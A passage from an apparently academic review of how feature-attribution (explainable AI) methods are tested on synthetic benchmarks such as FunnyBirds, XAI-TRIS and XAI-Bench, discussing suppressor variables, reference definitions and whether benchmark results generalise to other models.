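Correctness was the weak point of every method. On ResNet-50, the four scores in the table correspond to rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.18. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may find the important areas without showing their relative importance, or that a single map may be too simple to describe the network.

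Small differences in overall score mean little, since retraining a network changed the score by up to 0.039. The results also lack a control map with the same value at every pixel. Such a map would rank the parts by size, because part scores are sums over pixels. If networks tend to rely more on large parts, it would score above 0.5 without containing any information about the network.

### How ProtoPNet's score changed

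FunnyBirds can also be used to test prototype networks, whose heatmaps other researchers had used as a reference. In 2023, ProtoPNet's overall score was 0.48, the lowest of any explanation to which all the tests could be applied. Its correctness was 0.24, which corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so the explanations tended to reverse the right order. This is strange because the maps are made from the network's own similarities.

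Hesse and colleagues used ProtoPNet's boxes around matching patches rather than its similarity maps. Each box got a single value, the prototype's similarity times its weight in the last layer. Of 1,000 such patches, 26.3 per cent touched no part of the bird and 18.5 per cent contained four or five parts.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, objected that the other methods had been judged on their heatmaps. In one example, a box covered almost the whole bird and so added 333 to the eyes' score, while the similarity map added zero. They multiplied each prototype's similarity map by the prototype's weight, added together the maps for the species, and summed the result inside each part. Using their own code and networks, they measured a correctness of 0.73 and attributed the improvement to the maps.

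They later added an erratum. After Hesse and colleagues published their ProtoPNet code, Opłatek and colleagues found an error in it. Correcting that error alone produced most of the difference. The completeness and overall scores in the table's last two columns follow from the published results of the individual tests.

| Score | Boxes, as published in 2023 | Boxes, error corrected | Summed similarity maps, error corrected |
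|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Correcting the error accounts for 0.51 of the rise in correctness, and the choice between boxes and maps accounts for 0.08. The corrected score of 0.83 is higher than any correctness score in the 2023 results. *SIC* (2025), which presents another self-explaining network, still lists ProtoPNet at the old figure of 0.24, beside 0.72 for its own network.

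The corrected result shows that a weighted sum of all the prototypes' heatmaps, instead of one prototype's map, gives a fairly good idea of which parts this network relies on. But its score of 0.83 is a rank correlation of 0.66, and RISE reached 0.58 on the transformer. A reference can't reliably distinguish good methods from mediocre ones if it is hardly closer to the measured importances than the methods it is used to test.

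The result may also be specific to ResNet-50. In the original paper, correctness with summed maps was 0.73 for ProtoPNets with a ResNet-50 backbone, but 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet169, no better than chance. The erratum gives no new figures for VGG19 or DenseNet169. One of the three backbones that Amorim and colleagues used to rank attribution methods was a smaller DenseNet.

Newer prototype networks get widely different results on the same birds. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) turned similarity maps into part scores in much the same way as Opłatek and colleagues. Turbé and colleagues' own network, ProtoFM, has an overall score of 0.92, higher than all 24 combinations from 2023. Another network, ProtoViT, did well on several tests but gave non-zero importance to an average of 504 prototypes, so showing only the top three or four would leave out most of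 them.

A third, PIP-Net, scored zero on target sensitivity. Turbé and colleagues conclude that its prototypes often fail to highlight the features that distinguish the species. But random maps would score about 0.5, so a score of exactly zero may have another cause. The test requires one map to put strictly more attribution on a part than the other map does, so a tie counts as a failure. PIP-Net uses very few prototypes for each prediction. If none of them supports either of the two other species, both maps are empty and the maps tie.

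### Silhouettes and opposite rankings

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted FunnyBirds to other kinds of data in 2026. For black-and-white images, they turned each bird into a white silhouette on black. Species that had differed only in colour became identical, so the researchers kept one from each group, which left 47 classes. A ResNet50 with a newly trained final section reached an F1 of 0.89 on the silhouettes. To measure a part's importance, they turned its pixels black and recorded how much the network's output fell. They then assigned that value to every pixel in the part.

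They compared the saliency maps with this reference pixel by pixel, using SIM, AUC and KL divergence (where lower is better).

| Method | SIM | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

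LIME is the worst method by SIM and the best by the other two measures. To see how this can happen, suppose a picture has 100 pixels, 20 of them in the bird. The reference gives four tail pixels 0.2 each and the other 16 bird pixels 0.0125 each. One map gives all 20 bird pixels the same value, and another puts all its value on three of the tail pixels.

| Map | SIM | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
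| Whole bird, evenly | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Three tail pixels | 0.60 | 0.58 | Infinite, unless the formula includes a small constant |

The even map separates the bird from the background perfectly, which is all that AUC measures here, but it assigns far too little importance to the tail. The narrow map gets more of the amounts right, so its SIM is higher. Its AUC is close to chance because it assigns zero to 17 of the 20 relevant pixels, the same value as the background. KL divergence also penalizes these omissions.

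LIME resembles the even map because of how it was set up. It divided the silhouettes into patches with an algorithm that follows edges, and because the silhouettes were white on black, the patches separated the bird from the background almost automatically. It also covered patches with black, so covering a background patch changed nothing. KernelSHAP used the same kind of patches and had the second-highest AUC, though it used only 25 samples per picture, compared with LIME's 1,500. For both methods, the patches may have contributed more to the AUC than the scores did.

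Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give a different explanation for the low AUC of the gradient-type methods, which is that this version of AUC penalizes maps that favour the centre. Their definition doesn't support that, because it compares relevant pixels with pixels from random locations, so highlighting the middle of the picture should help if the bird is there. The low AUC of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT is especially puzzling. With a black baseline, black background pixels should score exactly zero, and any bird pixel with a positive score would outrank them. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that most bird pixels scored zero, or that negative scores were about as common as positive ones.

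The spread of the results also makes the gradient-type methods' lead on SIM look doubtful. Their average is 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.38 × 0.62), or 0.49, and only if every picture scores exactly 0 or 1. Most pictures must therefore have scored close to 0 or 1. Yet the plain gradient's AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.026 around 0.5, so it can't have ranked the relevant pixels well in the pictures with a high SIM. Perhaps both the map and the reference were nearly uniform in those pictures. LIME's SIM varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.16), which suggests moderate overlap on most pictures.

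### Turning the outline into a time series

For time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues traced the silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of each point from the shape's centre. A circle would give a flat line, and a tail that sticks out gives a hump. They removed parts from the picture and traced the outline again, measuring from the original centre, so the change to the series corresponds to a real change of shape. The longest series has 1,251 steps. (They also ran an experiment on tabular data, where the intervention lowers a feature by one small step instead of removing it.)

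The classifier had an F1 of only 0.63, but the reference measures whatever it learned.

| Method | SIM | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

T-SHAP estimates SHAP scores for stretches of the series, while KernelSHAP treated each step as a separate feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's failure to treating steps separately when neighbouring steps depend on one another, and to using a small set of background examples as a baseline.

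KernelSHAP probably returned scores for only a handful of steps. If a reference is spread evenly over 1,251 steps, a map that marks only ten of them can have a SIM of at most 10/1,251, or 0.008. Its AUC would be almost exactly 0.5, since nearly all steps would be tied at zero. KernelSHAP's results match this pattern, but the measures can't show whether the steps it scored were well chosen.

RISE had the opposite advantage because its maps vary slowly and the reference is constant along each part. The maps vary slowly because RISE's masks came from a grid of 16 cells stretched smoothly over the series. A completely flat map might not do much worse on SIM. It would score 0.5 if the relevant parts covered half the series evenly. RISE's AUC of 0.71 is better evidence than its SIM score that it found some of the right places.

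### Equal values for every pixel of a part

Removing a whole tail measures the importance of the tail, not of its tip or its edge. Hesse and colleagues compare the total attribution for each part, so they need no assumption about single pixels. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have to assume that all pixels of a part are equally important.

This is unlikely to be true of a silhouette. The inside of a white shape is uniform, so a map that correctly marks only the outline scores lower here, as it does when compared with the masks of synthetic shapes.

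Giving each pixel the full importance of its part also favours large parts. Suppose removing the eyes lowers the output four times as much as removing the tail, but the eyes cover 20 pixels and the tail covers 400. Each eye pixel gets 4 and each tail pixel gets 1. After scaling, the tail has 400/480, or 83 per cent, of the total importance in the reference. Dividing each part's importance among its pixels would give the tail 20 per cent.

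Removing smaller pieces would show which pixels within a part matter, but a bird with half a tail is unlike anything in the training data unless the designers include such birds. Even removing whole parts may cause the same problem in silhouettes. Eyes can lie inside the outline of the head, so turning their pixels black leaves a hole, whereas a bird drawn without eyes would have a solid white head.

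### When either of two parts is enough

Removing one part at a time fails when the parts can replace each other, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out for deletion tests. Let b be 1 if the beak is present and 0 otherwise, and define w the same way for the wings. Three simple networks each give the whole bird a score of 1, and the table shows how far that score falls when parts are removed. For the SHAP scores, the baseline is a bird with neither part.

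| Score | Fall without beak | Fall without wings | Fall without both | SHAP (beak, wings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: max(b, w) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Both are needed: b·w | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Each adds half: (b + w)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the first network, removing one part at a time gives both parts zero importance, even though the network uses only those two parts. An attribution method that highlighted them would therefore seem wrong. The benchmark's tests then conflict, because distractibility counts both parts as unimportant and penalizes a map for marking either, but only a map that marks both passes the deletion check.

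This situation must be common in FunnyBirds. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations of parts, the chance that some other species differs from a given one only in the tail is about 14 per cent, and the chance that one differs only in the eyes is about 4 per cent. The four remaining parts therefore usually still identify the bird, and the network has learned from incomplete birds to name the species with full confidence. The beak, tail and wings alone would identify it about 81 per cent of the time.

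A network that had learned its task perfectly would therefore keep its answer and its confidence after most single removals. Its score before the softmax could still fall without changing the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If removing the beak lowers the scores of all 50 species by 2, the beak has an importance of 2 but no effect on the probabilities. The order of the five importances may then reflect changes that hardly matter to the prediction. This could help explain the low correctness scores, along with the two reasons that Hesse and colleagues suggest. Measuring the fall relative to the runner-up's score would help show how large the effect is.

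Removing both parts together reveals the redundancy in the first network, because the output falls by 1 more than the sum of the falls from removing each part alone. When both parts are needed, it falls by 1 less than that sum, and when each part adds half, it falls by exactly that sum. But removing pairs isn't always enough, because if any three of the five parts identify a species, removing any two doesn't change the answer.

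Averaging each part's effect over all subsets of parts, as SHAP does, gives redundant parts credit no matter how many there are. Testing every subset is rarely possible for pixels, but five parts have only 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so the 500 test birds would require 16,000 pictures. The training pictures already cover these combinations, since they lack anywhere from zero to all five parts.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one part at a time treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which may not be true. They argue that most attribution methods give each feature one score, so it isn't yet sensible to evaluate more than individual parts. This is a good reason not to grade methods on pairs of parts, but a weaker one for preferring single deletions to averages over subsets, which also give one number per part.

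However, the averages also lose information. All three networks in the table have the same SHAP scores, although removing the beak affects them quite differently. Using SHAP scores as the reference would also favour methods that estimate them. Publishing the outputs for all 32 subsets would avoid having to choose one measure, because anyone could calculate single falls, pair effects or SHAP scores from them.

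### Replacing a part instead of removing it

A designer can also replace a part with one from another species, and this may change the order of importance. A network trained on incomplete birds treats a missing beak as neutral but a wrong beak as evidence against the species. Suppose the right tail adds 2 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 1, while the right beak adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 4. Removing the tail lowers the score by 2 and removing the beak lowers it by 1, but replacing the tail lowers it by 3 and replacing the beak lowers it by 5.

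*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) graded attribution methods on FunnyBirds under two kinds of replacement. Averaged over the same three types of network, the rank correlation with the measured importances was 0.30 for both RISE and KernelSHAP, 0.27 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for DeepLIFT. *DECAF* also reran the original removal test for RISE and came within 0.005 of the published scores on all three networks, so that part of the benchmark is reproducible. Those scores correspond to an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.30 under replacement, but the original test used 6,000 masks per picture and the replacement test used 512.

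The most telling figure is a correlation of only 0.32 between two rankings of the parts, neither of which came from an attribution method. Both ranked the parts by how much changing each one affected the network's output, but they used different replacements. The difference in replacements can't explain all of the disagreement, because the same procedure reached only 0.37 on ImageNet photographs, where both measurements deleted the same patches.

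## What "important" means, and how the definition favours some methods

Two measurements of a bird part's importance can disagree because they change the part in different ways. A more basic dispute is whether affecting the output is enough to make a feature important. Under the dependence definition, which the hand-set networks and FunnyBirds both use, a feature is important if the model's output depends on it. Under the association definition, an important feature must also be statistically associated with the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) set out both definitions and argue for the second in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*.

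The two definitions often give the same result, because a feature that is unrelated to the label usually does little to improve a model's predictions. They give different results for suppressor variables.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a dataset has two features. The first, x1, is a signal plus noise, and the second, x2, is the same noise by itself. The label is the signal. If the signal and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then x1 alone explains half of the label's variance. The model f = x1 − x2 recovers the label exactly, so the best model gives x2 a weight of −1 even though x2 is independent of the label.

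If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, then x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the output is 1. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x2 to zero raises it by 2. Because the model is linear, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with an all-zero baseline all give the scores (3, −2). These scores are correct under the dependence definition, but the association definition requires x2 to get zero. If the scores still have to add up to the output, x1 then gets 1.

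The best argument for the association definition is that people may take a high score to mean that a feature is associated with what the model predicts. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex has a high score may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease or even causes it. Similarly, people tend to read a highlighted brain region as a correlate of the disease.

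The association definition also has a practical advantage, because it depends only on the data. Anyone who generates the data knows which features are associated with the label, whatever model they train later.

That advantage is also its main weakness as a test of faithfulness. The models x1 − x2 and x1 get the same list of important features, although only the first uses x2. If the sensor for x2 failed and returned 0, the first model's output in the example would jump from 1 to 3, and a user could not have foreseen this from the scores (1, 0). An auditor who wants to know whether a diagnostic model uses the patient's sex also needs the dependence definition. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose that definition in their 2026 framework because they argue that an explanation should describe how the model reaches its prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations.

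I think the dependence definition is the right one for testing attribution methods, and that the clinician's mistake is a reason to explain what the scores mean. The association definition is more useful for someone who uses a model to learn about a disease.

### How common methods score a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out what several methods do with a slightly more general version of the example. The label is −1 or 1. The noise in the two features has standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. The weights of the best classifier are then in the ratio

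w2/w1 = −c·s1/s2

If c·s1 is larger than s2, the suppressor gets a larger weight than the feature that carries the signal. Their formulas give the results below for variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which they use in one of their illustrations, and a correlation of 0.8, which I chose. The last two rows show permutation importance, measured as the rise in expected squared error after shuffling a feature's values among the examples.

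| Measure | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Deletion, by setting the feature's weight to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |

Deletion tests therefore favour the dependence definition. Deleting the suppressor makes the model perform worse, so methods that highlight it score higher. Wilming and colleagues treat this as a fault in the tests, but it is the right result under the dependence definition.

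The pattern, a method Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for interpreting linear models, does give the suppressor zero. It is the covariance of each feature with the model's output, here divided by the output's variance. For f = x1 − x2 in the first example, the output equals the signal, which varies with x1 but not with x2, so the pattern is (1, 0).

However, the pattern gives x2 a score of zero because the model that uses x2 has removed the noise completely. The model f = x1 ignores x2, but its output still contains the noise, so x2 varies with the output and the pattern is (1, 0.5). The score of 0.5 is an error under both definitions, since x2 neither affects this model's output nor has any association with the label.

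### Tests on images with suppressor pixels

Wilming and colleagues generated synthetic images by adding together a fixed signal pattern multiplied by the label, a distractor pattern multiplied by a random number, and noise. They trained linear classifiers on the images and tested methods including LRP, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. Most of the methods couldn't distinguish the associated pixels from the suppressors.

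We can learn little about faithfulness from this result. The classifiers were linear, so their weights show which pixels they used, but a method that returned exactly those weights would also have failed. The pattern-based methods did best, but the ground truth was the signal pattern, and according to the paper, the linear pattern converges to it as the amount of data grows.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to non-linear tasks. Its pictures are 64×64 pixels and contain T and L shapes, each made of four blocks. In the linear task, one class has a T at the top left and the other has an L at the bottom right. A second task is similar but multiplies the shape and the background instead of adding them. In the RIGID task, the network must tell a T from an L at any position and in any of four rotations. In the XOR task, every picture contains both shapes, each brighter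 or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. The answer key is the set of pixels in the shapes.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors, because a pixel just outside a shape has nearly the same noise as one inside it. With the smoothing that Clark and colleagues used, the noise in two pixels five apart has a correlation of about 0.94, so subtracting one pixel from the other would remove about 88 per cent of the noise variance.

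The networks seem to have used this. In the linear task with white noise, the three kinds of model were 88 to 90 per cent accurate when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the picture. With smoothed noise, they were at least 99.9 per cent accurate, although the shape's weight was only 0.02.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods and found that most scored worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. The drop was clearest in the RIGID task, when measured by the share of attribution inside the shapes. Clark and colleagues count attribution on the background as false positives. Under the dependence definition, some of it was probably correct, because those pixels were useful to the networks.

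They also scored four maps made without access to the network: random values, the picture itself and the outputs of two edge detectors. With smoothed noise, one edge detector, a Laplace filter, beat nearly all the attribution methods in the RIGID and XOR tasks. The smoothed background has hardly any sharp edges, so an edge detector finds little except the shapes.

This comparison is an excellent control that most other benchmarks with synthetic images lack. But it counts against the benchmark at least as much as against the attribution methods. If a map with no information about the network can get one of the best scores, a high score isn't evidence that a method explains the network. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the RIGID results because they had to make the shapes very conspicuous for the networks to learn the task.

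### Features that matter only in combination

The XOR task also exposes a problem with the association definition. Each shape is bright in half the pictures of each class and dark in the other half, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Wilming and colleagues' 2021 wording applies the definition to one pixel at a time, which means that no pixel is important. Clark and colleagues' answer key for this task agrees only with their own broader wording, which also includes features associated with the label "by construction", although they say it agrees with the 2021 definition.

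If the definition included associations between the label and groups of features, XOR pixels would count as important again, but so would suppressors, because x1 and the suppressor x2 together predict the label better than x1 alone. Both kinds of feature help predict the label only when another feature is known.

One way to separate them is to count a feature as important only if it belongs to a group that is associated with the label, but is not associated with it at all when any member is left out. A pixel from the T and a pixel from the L form such a group, but x1 and x2 do not, because x1 alone is still associated with the label.

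### Removing suppressors from explanations of non-linear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to satisfy both definitions with a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as the one LIME produces. It then computes how each feature varies with the approximation's output across training examples, giving the most weight to those near the input. The researchers use this output instead of the true label because the label would explain the task rather than the model.

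They illustrate the method with three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where s1 and s2 are signals and d is noise. The label is the sign of s1·s2, and the best classifier uses the sign of

(x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3)

At s1 = 1, s2 = 2 and d = 0.5, the gradient of this product is (2, 1, −1), so x3 gets a quarter of the attribution. Gjølbye and colleagues derive PatternLocal scores in the proportions (2, 1, 0), and in their simulation the score for x3 was almost zero.

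The derivation has a gap, because it uses the covariances of the whole dataset even though the method gives nearby examples more weight. This weighting weakens the correlations that reveal x3 as noise, so x3 gets more of the attribution as the explanation becomes more local. If d has variance 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, I calculate that x3 gets 10 per cent of the attribution. With a standard deviation of 0.32, it gets 21 per cent, close to the 25 per cent it gets from the gradient.

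PatternLocal also shares the pattern's other weakness, which is that it can give weight to a feature the model doesn't use. In the two-feature example, a perfect linear approximation of a model that uses only x1 has the weights (1, 0). If all the training examples are weighted equally, PatternLocal changes these weights to (1, 0.5).

On XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the XOR and RIGID tasks, except in the RIGID task with smoothed noise. There it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. The researchers also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions. These lesions have no clear edges, so the edge detectors failed in the examples shown.

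They chose every method's settings by minimizing the distance to the answer key on a separate set of pictures, so the results are best cases, as on CLEVR-XAI. This procedure also selects the settings that best match the association definition. An evaluation based on how the networks themselves used the background could have favoured different settings and perhaps a different method.

### A reference that is almost a gradient

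Choosing the dependence definition doesn't remove this kind of advantage, because there are many ways to measure how much an output depends on a feature. In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a small network on tables with three features, each taking values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100. The label is 1 if

0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2) > 0.6

and 0 otherwise. For the reference, they lowered one feature by a single step and recorded how much the network's output fell. This avoids choosing a baseline, and the altered input always remains within the range of the training data.

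| Method | SIM | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

LORE is a rule-based method that they adapted to produce feature scores. The gradient's near-perfect result follows almost entirely from the definition of the reference. For a small step, the fall in the output is approximately the step size times the gradient:

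f(x) − f(x with x_j lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 · ∂f/∂x_j

Scaling the reference to sum to 1 cancels the 0.01, which leaves the gradient scaled in the same way.

We can predict the approximate scores without training a network. The table below uses the sum in the label rule in place of a trained network, with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = x3 = 0.5. Integrated Gradients uses an all-zero baseline, as in the experiment.

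| | x1 | x2 | x3 | SIM with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, one step down | 0.235 | 0.510 | 0.255 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.228 | 0.515 | 0.257 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.651 | 0.233 | 0.116 | 0.58 |

Integrated Gradients is not wrong here, because x1 contributes most of the total. A small change in x1 has little effect only because its sine curve has nearly levelled off at 0.9. If the reference were the fall in the output when a feature drops to zero, Integrated Gradients would score 1 and the gradient 0.58. Integrated Gradients also did well on AttributionLab's colour counter when its baseline matched the reference's definition of an absent feature.

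The experiment is a valid way to check that gradient software works. But it can't justify recommending gradients for tabular data, because a different method would have ranked first under another reasonable reference.

### A reference with the same form as a new method

The risk is greater when the same researcher designs both the method and the reference. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) proposes a method that multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a filtered gradient. To build the filter, Katakam combines the gradients from all training examples in a matrix and keeps only the directions in which the network's score changes consistently.

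The benchmark has three tasks, each with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. In the linear task, the reference score for a feature is its weight in the labelling formula times its distance from the average, ignoring the sign. In the two non-linear tasks, it is the feature's value times the gradient of the labelling formula. The table shows results for two of the tasks. The noise share is the percentage of attribution on features that don't affect the label.

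| Method | Rank correlation, linear | Noise share, linear | Rank correlation, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 6.6% | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 17.2% | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 16.0% | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 24.5% | 0.432 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 29.9% | 0.431 |

The form of the reference matters most when features interact. In the interaction task, one class score is the product of two features plus a third, a·b + c. When a = 1, b = 1.5 and c = 1, and each feature averages zero, the reference scores are 1.5 each for a and b and 1 for c. Exact SHAP scores split the product equally between a and b, giving them 0.75 each, so a method that computed SHAP perfectly would rank c first, which is wrong under this reference.

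But sharing the reference's form can't fully explain AGOP-IxG's lead, because input × gradient has nearly the same form and came last in the linear task. The filter made the difference, and it may have done so by removing evidence that the network relied on irrelevant features. Katakam takes the reference from the labelling formula, not from the trained network, and the labels contain random errors. On the two non-linear tasks, the network fitted every training example, including the errors, but was right on only 84 to 85 per cent of new ones, so it had memorized details of the training data, probably including some values of the irrelevant features.

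If so, part of the attribution that input × gradient gives to those features is correct under the dependence definition. A filter that removes this part makes the map a better match for the labelling formula but a worse match for the network. Katakam leaves out misclassified examples for a similar reason, because attribution to noise features in those examples may show what the network used. But the same network classified the remaining examples, so it may have used noise features there too.

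Katakam also ran ROAR on two real datasets. AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods on the income dataset and third on the credit card default dataset, and all the differences were at most 0.01. Katakam attributes these results to ROAR testing an average ranking over many examples, while AGOP-IxG is meant for single predictions.

### Exact Shapley values from a known distribution

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, which uses Shapley values as one of its references. For each group of features, the main version keeps those features at their actual values and averages the model's output over the values the other features could have, given the known ones, rather than replacing missing features with a fixed baseline. It then averages each feature's effect on this expected output over all orders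 in which features can be added, as SHAP does.

With real data, nobody knows the distributions that this calculation needs. XAI-Bench generates its features from known distributions, so it can work them out. If the features follow a joint normal distribution, for example, the unknown ones (group 1) still follow a normal distribution once we know the others (group 2), with

mean = μ₁ + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹(x₂ − μ₂)

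covariance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹Σ₂₁

Here μ contains the averages, and Σ contains the covariances within and between the two groups. Like any exact Shapley calculation, this one is practical only for small tables.

The suppressor example, f = x1 − x2 at the input (3, 2), shows how this differs from a fixed baseline. Suppose the signal and noise are normally distributed. If we know neither input, we expect an output of 0. If we know only that x1 is 3, we expect 1.5, because on average half of x1 is signal. If we know only x2, we still expect 0. If we know both, the output is 1. So if we learn x1 first, it adds 1.5 and x2 then subtracts 0.5. If we learn x2 first, it adds nothing and x1 then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2.

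| Scoring rule | Scores for f = x1 − x2 | Scores for f = x1 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with an all-zero baseline | (3, −2) | (3, 0) |
| Shapley values from the known distribution | (1.25, −0.25) | (2, 1) |
| Only features associated with the label, same total | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

In the last column, the second rule gives a third of the attribution to a feature that the model does not use, because knowing x2 helps us to guess x1. Liu and colleagues are aware of this, and they recommend a second version for explanations that are "true to the model", such as why a model refused a loan. This version treats the known features as independent of the others. They recommend the first version for explanations that are "true to the data", such as which genes affect the response to a drug. XAI-Bench includes both versions.

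The results largely follow what each method was designed to compute. The table covers a neural network trained on features with a correlation of 0.5. The second column shows the correlation with exact Shapley values, and the third shows the correlation with the change in the output when a single feature becomes unknown. Monotonicity measures whether adding features in order of their scores changes the output by growing amounts.

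| Method | Exact Shapley values | One feature unknown | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP made for correlated features, so it should come closest to Shapley values that account for the correlations. Its lead over SHAP is good evidence that it estimates those values well. MAPLE combines a local linear approximation with similar training examples. breakDown adds features greedily, starting with those that have the greatest effect. Liu and colleagues say that this makes breakDown particularly well suited to monotonicity, the only measure here on which it beats the others. But all the monotonicity scores are so close to the random one that the measure hardly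 separates the methods.

The ranking reversed more clearly for a decision tree trained on simulated data about wine quality. SHAPR again had the highest correlation with the exact Shapley values, at 0.945. But on XAI-Bench's version of ROAR, where higher is better, it scored 0.549, the lowest of any method and well below the 0.698 for random attributions.

### What the whole function settles

We know the exact function in each example, so we can tell which features can change the output. An attribution to x2 for the model f = x1 is therefore an error under the dependence definition, however strongly x2 correlates with x1. To divide the output among the features that do matter, we also need to decide what to compare the input with and how to share the effect of an interaction.

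Testers can still judge a method fairly by comparing its results with the exact values of the quantity it is meant to estimate. For example, comparing KernelSHAP with exact SHAP scores for the same baseline shows how large its sampling errors are. But this can't show whether SHAP scores are more useful than gradients. That depends on whether someone wants to know how a small change in the input would affect the output or how much each feature contributed to the whole output.

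Another option is to test on linear functions of independent features, for which the main scoring rules agree if they share a baseline. Most of the methods in XAI-Bench had correlations above 0.9 on such data. But this test, like Guidotti's linear image classifier, leaves out interactions and correlated features, where the methods' attributions differ most and the choice of reference most affects the ranking.

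## Whether results on constructed benchmarks hold for other models

People usually use an attribution method to explain a model of their own, such as a hospital's X-ray classifier or a bank's credit model. Results on synthetic birds or coloured pixels matter to them only if those results help predict how the method will perform on their model.

A method's failure on a constructed benchmark is stronger evidence about other models than its success. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME in 2016 as a way to explain any classifier. A wrong answer on one network is enough to refute a claim that broad, as Zhang and colleagues argued about their hand-set network, if the reference answer is right for that network and the method's settings are reasonable. The method may still work on the X-ray classifier, but its users now need a specific reason to think so.

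A failure is most useful when we know its cause, because we can then tell which other models it might affect. In Brandt and colleagues' hand-set network, Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern because the network distinguished positions only after the layer Grad-CAM uses. The same failure could occur in any network with this structure, including one that has to distinguish a shadow on the left lung from one on the right.

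Passing a benchmark is much weaker evidence about other models than failing one. A method that passes on ten networks picked at random from a population could still fail on 26 per cent of that population, because a method with that failure rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing all ten. The models of interest, such as X-ray classifiers, may not belong to the population at all, since benchmark designers choose networks that are easy to check. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say their synthetic results complement evaluation in real applications but do not replace it.

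Tests on simple functions also miss a problem that appears only with complex ones. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much an explanation narrows down which function the model computes. Many functions fit the model's output for one input, but fewer also fit the explanation. The paper calls an explanation informative if this smaller set is less complex than the larger one, measuring a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

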